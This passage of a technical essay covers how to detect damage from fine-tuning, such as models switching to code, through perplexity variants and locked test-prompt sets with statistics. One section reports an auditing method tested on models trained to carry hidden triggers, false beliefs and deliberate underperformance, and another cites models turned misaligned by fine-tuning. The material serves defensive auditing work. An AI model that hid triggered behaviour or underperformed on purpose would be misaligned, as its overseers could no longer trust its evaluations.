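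Sharper predictions alone can't explain the better text. Lowering the temperature also sharpens a distribution, but it never changes which token ranks first, so it has no effect on greedy decoding. When Li and colleagues lowered TinyLlama's temperature until its predictions were as sharp as the hyperfitted version's, 40% of the tokens in its text were distinct, the same as before, compared with 68% for the hyperfitted version. The hyperfitted version's top token also differed from the original's at 43% of steps.

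The researchers then tried to reproduce the effect by giving a fixed boost to the 500 tokens that hyperfitting had promoted most. This made the repetition worse, even when the boost was tiny. Hyperfitting must therefore promote different tokens in different contexts, and average loss on held-out text does not directly measure whether those changes in rank are good.

#### How good is the text?

Human raters preferred the overfitted models' long continuations, but they were not checking facts. In one published sample about the American politician John Breckinridge, the hyperfitted Llama dates the ratification of the Twelfth Amendment to 1805, a year too late. The original model gets the date right but has Breckinridge serving in the War of 1812, six years after he died. On MMLU, with five worked examples in the prompt, hyperfitting lowered the 8-billion-parameter Llama's accuracy from 66.6%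 to 60.2% and DeepSeek's from 49.4% to 48.4%. The rise in perplexity therefore partly reflected a real loss of ability, at least for Llama.

The follow-up relied mainly on measures of repetition and variety, which can't detect incoherence or false statements. It also used MAUVE, which scores how closely the overall distribution of generated text matches that of human text, from 0 to 1. Eight of nine combinations of model and dataset scored above 0.8, but Llama 3.2 3B scored only 0.27 on stories. Hyperfitting also didn't always reduce repetition much. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the share of repeated two-token sequences fell only from 66.2% to 65.2%.

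Training on so many stories could also make a model continue news articles as fiction. Carlsson and colleagues did not count such changes, but raters gave the Llama trained on fiction almost the same score on all three kinds of passage, between 40% and 41%, which would be surprising if it had often switched to fiction. For TinyLlama, the smallest model, the share of news continuations that contained more than five consecutive tokens from the training stories did rise from 14% to 47%. But a short shared phrase is far too little to count as a change of type, and blocking the models from copying longer sequences made little difference to the ratings.

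### What disagreement in both directions implies

Perplexity can both miss failures in how a model writes and raise false alarms, so a good score is not enough to accept the model's writing, or a bad score enough to reject it.

Changing the limit on how much perplexity may rise doesn't solve the problem. Hyperfitting raised Llama's perplexity almost eightfold and produced text that readers preferred. The curated BLOOM model's perplexity on web text rose by a factor of only 2.3, yet the model sometimes answered French with Python. The two ratios aren't strictly comparable because the models were scored on different texts, but any limit loose enough to accept the hyperfitted Llama would also accept the BLOOM model.

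These disagreements all arise because held-out perplexity measures how well a model predicts an author's words, not what the model itself writes. A hyperfitted model's perplexity rises sharply when the text contains words it would never write, while a model that switches to writing code may still have low perplexity. Comparing perplexity is safer between models trained in the same way, because their confidence is likely to be similar. For instance, the 70-billion-parameter Llama had the lowest perplexity and the best ratings among the original models, and again among the hyperfitted ones.

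A direct test of the central claim is still missing. It would count wrong-type outputs and measure perplexity on broad held-out text for the same models, before and after ordinary fine-tuning. The insecure-code replication has the counts but no perplexity, while Schallon measured perplexity without counting wrong-type outputs. Schallon has released all 150 completions, so anyone could classify them, but one completion per prompt would give only a rough estimate of how often each model fails.

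## When perplexity does give warning

Perplexity on twelve short prompts didn't separate Schallon's two retrained BLOOM models, but perplexity on 50 web texts separated them easily. It might do better in other cases too if testers chose more suitable text or left irrelevant tokens out of the average. *What is Wrong with Perplexity for Long-context Language Modeling?* (Fang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) makes this argument about long documents. It argues that when perplexity doesn't match a model's performance, the reason is that the averaged tokens are unrepresentative, not that log-likelihood is a flawed measure.

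### Severe damage from model editing

Perplexity is most reliable when a model is badly broken. Model editing changes a model's weights to replace a single fact, without retraining. In *The Butterfly Effect of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2024) found that one such edit can ruin a model. They used the editing method ROME to teach GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, that Elon Musk had acquired Twitter. The edited model then produced meaningless text.

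Running benchmarks after every edit would take too long, so the researchers proposed perplexity as a quick warning sign. They collected 10,000 English sentences from books, Wikipedia and web pages, but used only 50 of them for the largest experiments. To check the measure, they edited each of three models to 23 different perplexity levels and tested it on standard tasks. The unedited models scored between 37 and 68, and scores generally fell as perplexity rose. The researchers set the threshold for collapse at a perplexity of 1,000.

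The worst single edit raised GPT-J's perplexity from 50 to 184,391. Its accuracy on a two-choice test of everyday physical reasoning fell from 75% to 52%, close to chance, and its accuracy at predicting a missing word fell from 61% to zero. Perplexity also detected damage better than an existing check, which tests whether an edit has changed the answers to unrelated questions. One edit to GPT-2 XL passed that check even though the model's perplexity had reached 6,275 and its accuracy was close to chance.

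Later work adopted the test. *Resolving UnderEdit & OverEdit with Iterative & Neighbor-Assisted Model Editing* (2025) uses the same 50 sentences to check for collapse. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) reports that an edit stating that China is in Antarctica raised perplexity 50-fold, while a harmless edit barely changed it.

Yang and colleagues recommended perplexity only for detecting drastic changes, and their results support this limit. After 107 ordinary edits with another method, MEMIT, Llama 2 7B had a perplexity of 100, far below the threshold, but its score on a set of factual questions had fallen from 18.6% to 1.2%.

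*Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability to tell good evidence from bad* (Anand, 2026) shows that a moderate rise in perplexity can reveal little. Each model below is Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, before or after 1,000 edits.

| Editing method | Perplexity | Accuracy on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9.80 | 62.75% |
| MEMIT | 11.49 | 60.50% |
| LoRA, cautious settings | 28.96 | 62.75% |
| AlphaEdit | 30.70 | 27.50% |
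| LoRA, aggressive settings | 39.23 | 61.00% |

Two models have a perplexity of about 30, but one has kept all its accuracy and the other is close to the 25% expected from guessing. The cautious LoRA model was still damaged, however. When Anand gave it retrieved documents that contradicted each other, it answered 47.1% of questions correctly, down from 59.2% before editing. The MEMIT model did slightly worse, at 45.4%, although its perplexity had hardly risen.

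Tests that use teacher forcing have also overstated how well model editing works. In *The Mirage of Model Editing* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2025), success rates fell from about 96% in the usual tests to 38.5% when edited models had to answer realistic questions freely. The usual tests also cut each output to the length of the correct answer, so they couldn't detect the false information that models edited with two recent methods often added after the right answer. *Generalizable Lifelong Model Editing via Preference Optimization* (2026) now treats free-running generation as a core test, while *FisherEdit* (2026) still reports perplexity on Wikipedia text alongside task scores.

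A perplexity threshold of 1,000 on English sentences would detect a model that can no longer write English. It would almost certainly miss the Qwen model that answered ordinary questions with programs. That model's perplexity on prose answers may have risen by only 0.4%.

### A separate score for each domain

Reporting perplexity by domain keeps a large domain from hiding damage to a small one. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Language Model Fit* (Magnusson, Bhagia and colleagues, 2023) introduced Paloma, which covers 546 domains of English text and code. Earlier benchmarks had scored domains separately on a smaller scale. Paloma takes about 100,000 tokens from most domains, enough for a fairly stable estimate of each.

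The researchers trained six models that differed only in their training data. The one trained on C4 had a perplexity of 391,171 on a collection of arXiv papers and 14 on another collection of academic papers. The arXiv collection contained a lot of LaTeX, the code used to typeset papers, whereas C4's filters had kept mostly natural language. Perplexity can therefore be extremely sensitive to a text's format, which is encouraging for anyone using it to look for changes of emission type.

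Paloma also includes a macro average, the unweighted average of the domain perplexities. In the invented example of product manuals and French news, where overall perplexity fell by 23%, the macro average would rise from 17 to 35.

Paloma has no domains in other languages, so a tester worried about French or Chinese would have to add them. If perplexity rose on French prose and fell on code, that would suggest the model was drifting towards code. But separate scores don't help if the extra loss within a domain is small. In the earlier example where 89% of French completions switched to code at the end of a sentence, perplexity on French rose by just 1.1%.

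### Loss on selected tokens

Even within one domain, a small part of the vocabulary can largely determine the average loss. For one model and set of web domains, Magnusson and colleagues found that 5% of the vocabulary accounted for about half of the total loss because those tokens were so common.

Fang and colleagues developed LongPPL to measure how well models use long documents. A strong model first predicts every token twice, once with the full preceding text and once with only the most recent part, 4,096 tokens in the main experiments. LongPPL keeps a token if it meets two conditions:

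- The full text makes the token at least 7.4 times as likely as the shortened text does.
- The token has a probability of at least 13.5% given the full text, which excludes tokens that are hard to predict in any case.

LongPPL then scores the model under test on those tokens alone. In government reports, fewer than 10% of tokens met the first condition. Across a range of models, LongPPL had a correlation of −0.96 with scores on LongBench, a set of tasks with long inputs, compared with −0.11 for ordinary perplexity. Since both measures use the same log-likelihoods, this is strong evidence that averaging over all tokens caused the weaker correlation.

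LongPPL itself would be a poor test for emission-type collapse, because a switch to code usually has nothing to do with text thousands of tokens earlier. The useful idea is to score the places where a switch is likely to begin. Under the same assumptions as in the earlier calculations, this makes a large difference:

| Example | Rise in perplexity, all tokens | Rise in perplexity, selected tokens |
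|---|---|---|
| French article, 20% chance of code at each new sentence | 1.1% | 25% (first token of each sentence) |
| Qwen model fine-tuned on insecure code | 0.4% | 132% (first token of each answer) |

These increases would be hard to overlook. A tester could also check, without generating any text, which tokens gained the lost probability. If "import" now has a 20% chance after French sentences, the model is likely to write code there.

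The tester has to guess where switches begin. Scoring only sentence openings would have missed the Korean answer that turned into Chinese in the middle of a word. Scores on selected tokens can also be noisy. *Rethinking the Role of Efficient Attention in Hybrid Architectures* (2026) excludes texts with fewer than ten key tokens because their LongPPL scores sometimes jump to extreme values. Tokens selected for one purpose may also not suit another. *Effective Reasoning Chains Reduce Intrinsic Dimensionality* (2026) compared short reasoning strategies and found rank correlations of 0.60 and 0.62 for two versions of LongPPL and 0.82 for ordinary perplexity.

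### Automatic discovery of differences

In *BehaviorBox*, Tjuatja and Neubig (2025) try to replace guesswork with a program that finds the kinds of words on which two models differ. For each of about 80 million words from web pages, books, code and other text, they recorded 768 numbers representing its meaning and context, plus the probability each model gave it. They then grouped similar words using a sparse autoencoder, a small network that describes each word with a few of 3,000 features.

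The researchers kept a group only if the median difference in probability between the models exceeded 0.1 or one model's probability was typically more than 2.7 times the other's. Claude 3.5 Sonnet labeled each group and checked the label in a second round, and the researchers corrected or discarded labels that didn't fit.

The largest number of differences appeared between two models with almost the same perplexity, Llama 2 7B (9.86 per word) and OLMo 2 7B (9.80). Llama was better at predicting tabs in many contexts, while OLMo was better at predicting HTML in reference sections. An overall score would not show these formatting differences.

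Tjuatja and Neubig also tested whether these differences carried over to text the models generated. They chose eight strings, such as tabs and commas, and compared 500 texts from each of the 13-billion-parameter versions. Six of the eight differences were statistically significant in the expected direction. The exceptions were the HTML "less than" sign, which is the string most relevant to a switch into markup, and the "morrow" in "to-morrow", which didn't appear in any of the 1,000 texts.

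So probabilities on existing text often do predict what models write, but a tester should confirm each prediction. The method's thresholds could also discard an important warning. A 20% chance of code lowers the probability of each French sentence opening by a fifth, which is too little to meet the second condition. The drop would meet the first condition only for openings to which the original model gave a probability above 50%.

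### Ranking a model's own completions

Perplexity differencing, a method introduced in 2026, uses perplexity to decide which completions a person should read. Its developers designed it to reveal what a model learned in fine-tuning, including behaviour that was supposed to stay hidden. It has five steps:

1. Take about 10,000 fragments of three tokens each from general collections of text, such as C4.
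2. Have the fine-tuned model continue each fragment for up to 100 tokens with greedy decoding. With a chat model, the fragment can be the start of its reply to "Tell me anything."
3. Calculate the perplexity of each completion under the fine-tuned model and under a reference model, preferably the original.
4. Sort the completions so that those with low perplexity under the fine-tuned model and high perplexity under the reference come first.
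5. Read the top of the list.

The developers tried this on 76 models with 0.5 billion to 70 billion parameters. Researchers had trained these models to have hidden triggers, false beliefs, harmful tendencies or other unusual behaviour. For most of them, the top 100 completions included some that revealed the training. If a model had learned to produce an exact sentence in response to a secret trigger, that sentence usually ranked first and appeared repeatedly, even though the fragments didn't contain the trigger.

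The number of revealing completions varied widely. A model trained to assume that its user was female produced no clear sign of this in the top 100 completions and only a few in the top 200. A model trained to prefer cats mentioned them about as rarely as usual, but its top-ranked completion described the model as reflecting "the personality and interests of cats". The method failed to reveal deliberate underperformance in models trained to do it, and in one case found a habit of using double negatives instead.

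The developers checked completions by reading them, searching for keywords when a behaviour had distinctive wording, and using AI judges for less predictable behaviour such as insecure code. Their published counts use the combination of fragments and prompt format that worked best for each model, so someone examining an unfamiliar model should expect lower numbers or try several combinations.

A separate test on AuditBench, a benchmark with 14 hidden behaviours, is less prone to this problem because an AI agent had to identify each behaviour from the ranked completions. The agent succeeded 73% of the time on average, and the method helped it more than any other tool tested. A reference model from an unrelated family worked nearly as well as the original.

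Perplexity differencing should work well for detecting emission-type collapse, although the tests didn't include this kind of collapse. A three-token fragment gives little evidence about the kind of document it comes from, so the continuation depends heavily on the model's prior over document types, which fine-tuning has shifted. If the fine-tuned model writes Python after "The market in", the original model will likely assign a very low probability to the start of that program.

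A switch later in a completion is easier to miss, because the ranking still relies on an average. Suppose a 100-token completion turns from French to Python, and the fine-tuned model gives the first code token a probability of 0.5 while the original gives it 0.0001. If both models have a loss of 1 nat on each of the remaining 99 tokens, the fine-tuned model's perplexity is 2.71 and the original's is 2.95, a difference of 0.24. An all-French completion in a slightly unusual style, with a loss of 1 nat per token under the fine-tuned model and 1.2 under the original, would have a difference of 0.60 and rank higher. Sorting by the largest gap in loss on any single token would put the completion with the switch first.

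Greedy decoding also misses code tokens that rank second, even if sampling would often pick them. And because the list is sorted with the strangest completions first, 30 programs in the top 100 would not mean the model writes programs 30% of the time.

### Scoring completions under the original model alone

A simpler approach is to generate text with the fine-tuned model and score it under the original, on the theory that abnormal text will have high perplexity. But as the loops in the Gemma study showed, some very bad text is easy to predict. *Hacking Generative Perplexity* explains this by splitting the expected loss into two parts:

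average loss of a generated text = H(G) + D(G‖R)

Here G is the distribution of texts that the fine-tuned model writes, and R is the distribution under the model that scores them. H(G) measures the variety of the generated texts, and D(G‖R) measures how far G departs from R. A lower score can mean more normal text or just less variety. A model gets the best possible score by always writing the single text that is most likely under R. Held-out perplexity doesn't have this problem, because every model is scored on the same human-written text, so the variety doesn't change.

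*On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning* compared 48 combinations of model and training or steering method. In that comparison, perplexity had a rank correlation of zero with fluency as rated by an AI judge. The share of distinct words in each text, which falls when a model repeats itself, had a correlation of 0.81 with the same ratings.

Comparing two models largely avoids the repetition problem, because both predict a loop easily and their scores differ little. Counting distinct words also detects loops, but a varied Python program could pass that check and still have low perplexity. A tester who has only the original model's scores should therefore look at individual tokens. In the French example, the first code token has a surprisal of 9.2 nats under the original model, which stands out even though the average over the completion looks normal.

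### Failures that still need a reader

The most useful score depends on the failure, and with most failures some questions can be answered only by examining the model's output. These judgements are inferences from how the methods work, since none of the experiments tested them on emission-type collapse.

| Failure | Score most likely to reveal it | What a person still has to check |
|---|---|---|
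| Meaningless text after severe damage | Perplexity on ordinary sentences | Very little |
| Programs in answer to everyday questions | Loss on the first token of prose answers, or perplexity differencing | How often it happens |
| French articles that turn into Python | Loss at the start of French sentences | Whether the text returns to French |
| HTML tags around a good answer | Perplexity differencing | Whether the answer is intact |
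| English replies to Spanish questions | Loss on the first token of Spanish answers | Whether the original model does the same |
| Code triggered by an unusual word | None, unless the test text contains that word | Which prompts cause it |

The last case is the hardest to detect. Tülu 3 sometimes wrote needless code when a prompt contained formal words such as "elucidate", and random fragments or standard test sets might rarely include such a prompt.

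Perplexity also can't show whether a program was the wrong response, since the original model might easily predict the same 20 lines of Python whether the prompt asked for a script or asked about bread.

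## Designing a small locked set of test prompts

A tester can write prompts whose proper continuation is obvious, and so decide in advance whether each one calls for a program. The tester then runs the models on these prompts and reads the outputs. The set is locked if the tester fixes the prompts, sampling settings and scoring rules before seeing any results, and never uses the prompts for training or tuning.

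### Behavioural tests as a precedent

Software engineers often test a program by giving it inputs and checking the outputs, without looking at the code. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020) applied this idea to language software with a method they named CheckList. They tested a version of the language model BERT that judged whether a text was positive or negative. It was right on 92.7% of held-out examples but failed on 84.8% of simple test sentences such as "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't." Such sentences were probably too rare in the held-out data to affect the overall accuracy much.

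CheckList has three kinds of test, and each has a counterpart for emission types:

- **Minimum functionality test:** a simple case with one right answer. The opening of a French news story should lead to more French.
- **Invariance test:** a change that shouldn't matter. Replacing the name of the town should still lead to French.
- **Directional expectation test:** a change that should matter. Adding a request for a Python script should lead to code.

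In a user study, people who used CheckList wrote about twice as many tests as people without it and found almost three times as many bugs. The locked set uses the first kind of test. The other two are more useful for investigating a failure afterwards.

### Choosing domains and writing prompts

Suppose a developer fine-tunes a model on English product manuals, Python scripts and HTML help pages. The hypothetical design below has eight domains, five prompts per domain and ten samples per prompt, which gives 400 completions per model.

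| Domain | In the fine-tuning data? | Expected type | How one prompt begins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product manuals | Yes | English prose | "Unplug the coffee machine and let it cool." |
| Python scripts | Yes | Code | A function's name and a comment on what it does |
| HTML help pages | Yes | HTML markup | The header of a page and its first paragraph |
| Recipes | No | English prose | "Peel the apples and slice them thinly." |
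| Everyday questions | No | English prose | "My neighbour plays loud music at night." |
| French news | No | French prose | "Le marché ouvre à sept heures." |
| Spanish letters | No | Spanish prose | "Querida abuela, te escribo desde la playa." |
| Chinese travel writing | No | Chinese script | "清晨，我们沿着湖边散步。" |

A collapse is most likely to appear in the domains outside the fine-tuning data. The three domains inside it show whether the model still does what the developer trained it to do. They also guard against a misleading pass, because a model that could no longer write code would get a perfect score on a test with only prose prompts.

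Each prompt should be two or three sentences long to make the kind of document clear. Marchisio and colleagues removed several kinds of prompt from their benchmark that would also cause trouble here, including multiple-choice questions, requests for lists and questions with one-word answers. They also removed questions about American parks, presidents and brands, because a correct answer in another language might contain English names. A prompt that ends in a colon or an open bracket is also risky because it invites a list or code.

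If the model is a chat assistant, the tester can put a request to continue the text before each opening, in the same language as the opening. The request should be separate from the opening. When Marchisio and colleagues asked Command R to answer in another language, about 85% of responses passed their line-level test if the instruction stood alone at the start or end of the prompt, but only 69% did if it was part of a longer sentence.

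To check for ambiguity, the tester can have two people independently write down the expected type for each prompt, then drop any prompt on which they disagree.

### Length and sampling settings

Completions need to be long enough for late switches to appear. If a model has a 0.05% chance of switching to code at each token, about 5% of 100-token completions will contain a switch, compared with 18% of 400-token completions. This design allows up to 400 tokens. The tester should also record each completion's length, because a model that stops early has fewer chances to fail. A token limit can also favour a model whose tokenizer cuts text into smaller pieces, since that model writes less text before reaching the limit.

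The temperature, top-p value and numerical precision should match those that users will get. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) advises against lowering the temperature to make results vary less. In one of its examples, a model answers true-or-false questions, and its chance of being right is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across the questions. At a temperature of zero, each chance becomes either 0 or 1, and the variance between questions triples. Similarly, greedy decoding could turn a 30% chance of producing code into 0% on one prompt and a 60% chance into 100% on another.

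For models that can reason before they answer, the reasoning setting can matter even more. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B on medical advice, 75% of which was subtly harmful. He then tested whether the model would turn down resources or powers it didn't need. With reasoning on, it turned them down only 1.2 percentage points less often than a model fine-tuned on correct advice, a difference that could be due to chance. With reasoning off, the gap was 30.4 points. Kaplan did not study emission types, but a format learned in fine-tuning might also be hidden when reasoning is on, so both settings are worth testing if users can choose between them.

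### Control arms

A control arm is a comparison model that answers the same prompts under the same conditions. This design needs at least two: the original model and a copy of it fine-tuned on the same amount of different text. The other runs in the table are worth doing if the model being tested fails.

| Run | Rival explanation | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | Poor prompts, or a fault that was already there | It fails about as often |
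| Original fine-tuned on general text | Any fine-tuning would do this | It fails about as often |
| Fine-tuned model with the exact template from its training | Template error | The failures disappear |
| Fine-tuned model at full precision | Quantization | The failures disappear |
| Fine-tuned model with greedy decoding | Sampling of unlikely tokens | The failures disappear |
| Second fine-tune on the same data, with a new random seed | Luck in training | The second model rarely fails |

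The second control matters because fine-tuning can change behaviour whatever the data. In Kaplan's study, the original Qwen model refused 87% of harmful requests. A version fine-tuned on correct medical advice refused 79%, and one fine-tuned on harmful advice refused 62%. Without the middle figure, the whole 25-point drop would seem to come from the harmful advice, but about a third of it also appeared with correct advice. With only 35 questions, that third could be noise. The model fine-tuned on secure code was the equivalent control in the insecure-code replication.

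A template is the fixed text and special markers that surround a user's message. When Marchisio and colleagues instructed the base version of Command R in English to write in other languages, 1.1% of its responses passed the line-level test. Putting the same requests into a question-and-answer template raised this to 20.9%, and adding one worked example raised it to 90.7%. Testing the original model can't rule out a template error on its own, because the fine-tuned model may have learned a different template.

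Quantization, which stores weights at lower precision to save memory, can also cause errors. Marchisio and colleagues tested Command R+ at several levels of precision and found that only four-bit weights harmed its choice of language. If a failure persists under greedy decoding, the model is ranking a wrong token first, as Zhang and colleagues often found.

Server faults can also make a model's output worse. In August and September 2025, three infrastructure bugs degraded the output of Anthropic's Claude models. One was a server misconfiguration that caused errors during token generation, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025). The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop* reports that some outputs contained odd characters or broken code. A reader could mistake such errors for an effect of fine-tuning. Running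 all the arms on one server at about the same time reduces this risk. Kaplan did this for most comparisons and found that readings of the same unmodified model varied by up to about 3 points between servers.

Chance differences between training runs are harder to rule out. The blog post *Writing an LLM from scratch, part 32l* describes two small models with the same starting weights and training settings, trained on different hardware. Their test losses were close, at 3.54 and 3.58. After fine-tuning, they scored 18.7 and 11.9 on an instruction-following test, and a clear gap remained when the fine-tuning was repeated. A second pair of near-identical models scored 17.1 and 13.4, but both scored 13.6 after another round of fine-tuning. A single fine-tuned model is therefore weak evidence about its training data. Kaplan's repeated fine-tunes, however, agreed within their margins of error, so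 the variation is not always this large.

Running the same model twice also helps. *evalci* (2026), which introduces software for analysing evaluations, points out that two runs of one model can differ by more than the reported gap between two models. Kaplan calls comparing a model with itself a null test, because the true difference is zero. Across 40 arms, two samples from the same arm typically differed by about 3 points.

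### Locking the set

The tester should first try the procedure on a few pilot prompts, because unclear instructions and software bugs nearly always turn up at this stage. The pilot prompts must not go into the final set. After the pilot, and before any fine-tuned model has seen the final prompts, the tester writes down:

- the prompts, the expected type for each, and the template
- the models, sampling settings, seeds and maximum length
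- the rules for classifying completions, including empty ones
- the main comparison, and how large a rise will count as marked

The tester then computes a hash of these files, a short string of characters derived from their contents. Changing even one letter changes the hash, so anyone who has it can later check that the files have not changed.

Some researchers build this check into their software. In *Platonic Representations under Lossy Observations* (2026), the code won't run the main study if the plan doesn't match its recorded hash. In *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026), the software recomputes the hash whenever someone changes the project's files.

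A hash alone doesn't prove when the tester wrote the plan. *ContextEcho* (2026) acknowledges this about its 15 planning documents, for which the evidence of timing is the date written at the top of each. *Written Instructions Versus Searched Prompts* (2026) notes that only its private repository records the time of its freeze. The simplest solution is to post the hash somewhere public that records the date independently. The prompts can stay secret because the hash doesn't reveal them.

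The test prompts should be kept secret because a model may learn the right response to a prompt it has trained on while still failing on similar ones. Before fine-tuning, the developer should search the training data for the prompts and close copies of them, and remove any matches. The search should include text generated by other models, since someone may have used the test prompts to produce it.

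Developers must not use the locked set to choose among checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training. They often save many and keep the one with the best score. If that score comes from the locked set, it is no longer a fair estimate of how often the chosen model fails.

### How repeated use spoils a test set

Suppose 20 checkpoints all produce off-type text 10% of the time, and a developer tests each on 73 independent completions. The best of the 20 will, by luck, have a measured failure rate of about 4% on average, but it will still fail 10% of the time on new prompts.

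Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) showed the same effect with pure noise in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*. They generated 20,000 records, each with 10,000 random attributes and a random yes-or-no label, so no method could predict the labels with more than 50% accuracy. They held out half of the records and used the rest for training. They then picked attributes that seemed to correlate with the label in the same direction in both halves, and combined 500 of them into a classifier. Its accuracy on the held-out half was over 63%, because they had already used those records to choose the attributes.

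Dwork and colleagues list other ways of reusing held-out data, such as tuning a model's settings or deciding when to stop training. The effect also occurs outside simulations. *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2014) describes competitions on the website Kaggle, where entrants submit models many times to be scored on one test set. At the end, the organisers score the best entries on a new test set and often find significant overfitting to the old one.

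One way to reuse a test set more safely is Thresholdout, an algorithm by Dwork and colleagues that keeps the analyst from seeing the held-out data directly. If a result on the training data is close to the held-out result, the algorithm only confirms this. Otherwise, it returns the held-out result with noise added. But its precision depends on the square root of the number of independent examples, and their experiment used 10,000 held-out records. With 40 prompts, the answers would be too imprecise to be much use.

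*The Generic Holdout* (2018) suggests a method that gives only yes-or-no answers. A small team could do this by giving the locked set to a colleague who reports only whether a model passed. Repeated checks would still leak some information to the developer, so the safest rule is to use the set once for each decision. If a result leads to a change in training, the prompts become part of development, and the next model needs new ones.

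### Objections to locking

A locked set can become outdated if users start to write different prompts, or if the developer adds a new kind of training data that the eight domains don't cover. A published set may also end up in the training data of later models.

A locked set made up only of ordinary questions can miss misaligned behavior. Dubiński and colleagues tested versions of GPT-4.1 fine-tuned on insecure code that users had requested for educational purposes. These models gave almost no misaligned answers to standard questions. When the researchers put the same questions into text that resembled the training prompts, misaligned answers to some of them became more common. Versions of GPT-4o showed no comparable rise.

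The exact wording may also matter more than the domain. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) tested GPT-2 small on completing sentences with the right person's name. Swapping one phrase for another changed its accuracy by 85 percentage points. Larger models are probably less fragile, but *Measuring Intent Comprehension in LLMs* (2025) describes experiments by Brucks and Toubia in which the order, labels and framing of a prompt biased the answers. Telling the model to ignore these features did not remove the bias, and Brucks and Toubia conclude that no prompt is neutral.

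These are good reasons not to rely on the locked set alone. The tester can also keep a separate exploratory set, and freely add and rewrite prompts in it to look for failures. Perplexity differencing or an automated search for prompts that trigger failures can supply candidates. When the exploratory set reveals a problem, the tester writes new prompts on the same theme for the next locked set instead of copying the exploratory ones.

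Kaplan's study shows why fresh prompts are necessary. In a preliminary run, he tested seven kinds of behaviour and found the clearest changes in two. He then wrote new questions for those two. The drop in self-interest was about 18 points in the preliminary run and 12 points with the new questions. Some shrinkage is normal when a researcher picks out a result because it was large.

Replacing the prompts on a schedule keeps the set from going stale. A tester could write 120 prompts at the start, divide them at random into three sets of 40, and open a new set every six months. Running the old and new sets on the same model at each changeover would show whether the new prompts are harder.

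Wording is harder to handle. Kaplan used six paraphrases of each question, so an odd phrase is less likely to decide the result. Using the same wording for every model also helps, since a phrase that tends to produce code will often do so in the original too. But a phrase that affects only the fine-tuned model will still distort the comparison, and the best protection against that is to use more distinct prompts.

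### How much 400 completions can show

Suppose a model produces no off-type text in 50 independent completions, the number each BLOOM model wrote in Schallon's test. If its true failure rate is *p*, the chance of this result is (1 − *p*)⁵⁰. That chance falls to 5% when *p* is 5.8%, so a perfect score rules out only failure rates above 5.8%, at one-sided 95% confidence.

| Independent completions with no failures | Highest failure rate still compatible |
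|---|---|
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 73 | 4.0% |
| 299 | 1.0% |
| 400 | 0.7% |

The same formula gives the number of completions needed to catch a rare failure. If a model fails 1% of the time, a tester needs 299 independent completions for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. At a rate of 0.1%, the number is 2,995.

The usual textbook margin of error breaks down when there are no failures. Its standard error is the square root of *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*, where *p* is the observed rate, so the margin becomes plus or minus zero. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) found in simulations that the margin is also somewhat too narrow more generally. With 100 questions, nominal 95% intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. The paper recommends the Wilson interval or a simple Bayesian one. For no failures in 50, the two-sided 95% Wilson interval runs from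 0 to 7.1%.

#### Samples from one prompt are not independent

The design has 400 completions but only 40 prompts. If one French prompt leads to code nine times out of ten and another never does, further samples from either say little about French prompts in general. The approximate number of independent completions that would give the same information is:

effective number = *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)ρ)

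Here *n* is the total number of completions, *m* is the number per prompt and ρ is the correlation between completions of the same prompt. With a correlation of 0.5, the 400 completions give as much information as 400/5.5, or about 73, independent ones. A perfect score is then consistent with a true failure rate of up to 4.0%, rather than 0.7%.

| Prompts | Samples per prompt | Total completions | Effective number if ρ = 0.5 |
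|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 10 | 400 | 73 |
| 40 | 100 | 4,000 | 79 |
| 80 | 5 | 400 | 133 |
| 200 | 2 | 400 | 267 |
| 400 | 1 | 400 | 400 |

Taking ten times as many samples from the same 40 prompts would add almost no information. Using 80 prompts with five samples each, instead of 40 with ten, would nearly double the information with the same number of completions to read, so a tester who can write 80 good prompts should probably do that. The argument for ten samples per prompt is that good prompts take time to write, and that repeated samples show which prompts fail occasionally and which fail nearly every time.

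The correlation of 0.5 is an assumption. The tester can estimate the correlation from the results if some completions fail, but not if none do. In that case, the most cautious approach is to count each prompt once. With no failures on any of 40 prompts, the upper limit on the failure rate is then 7.2%.

Ignoring this kind of clustering can make results look far more precise than they are. On DROP, a reading test with several questions about each passage, Miller found a standard error of 0.44 when he treated the questions as independent and 1.34 when he allowed for the shared passages. His correction works well for large tests, but for small ones Bowyer and colleagues found that only a Bayesian model that included the clusters gave intervals of the right width.

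### Comparing two checkpoints

Some prompts are more likely than others to lead to off-type text in any model. A paired comparison removes much of this variation by subtracting one model's failures from the other's on each prompt. In the invented results below, A and B are two checkpoints that the developer had already chosen to compare. Neither checkpoint failed on the other 30 prompts.

| Prompt | Failures in 10, checkpoint A | Failures in 10, checkpoint B | Difference |
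|---|---|---|---|
| French news 1 | 2 | 5 | +3 |
| French news 2 | 0 | 3 | +3 |
| French news 3 | 4 | 8 | +4 |
| French news 4 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Recipes 1 | 0 | 2 | +2 |
| Recipes 2 | 1 | 4 | +3 |
| Spanish letters 1 | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Spanish letters 2 | 8 | 7 | −1 |
| Chinese travel 1 | 0 | 1 | +1 |
| Everyday questions 1 | 3 | 8 | +5 |
| **All 40 prompts** | **25 of 400 (6.25%)** | **45 of 400 (11.25%)** | **+20** |

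Checkpoint B failed 5 percentage points more often. To find the margin of error, the tester calculates the difference in failure rate for each of the 40 prompts, including those where it is zero, and divides the standard deviation of these differences by the square root of 40.

| Method | Standard error | 95% interval for the rise |
|---|---|---|
| Paired by prompt | 2.0 points | 1.0 to 9.0 points |
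| By prompt, but unpaired | 4.6 points | −4.1 to 14.1 points |
| 400 completions treated as independent | 2.0 points | 1.1 to 8.9 points |

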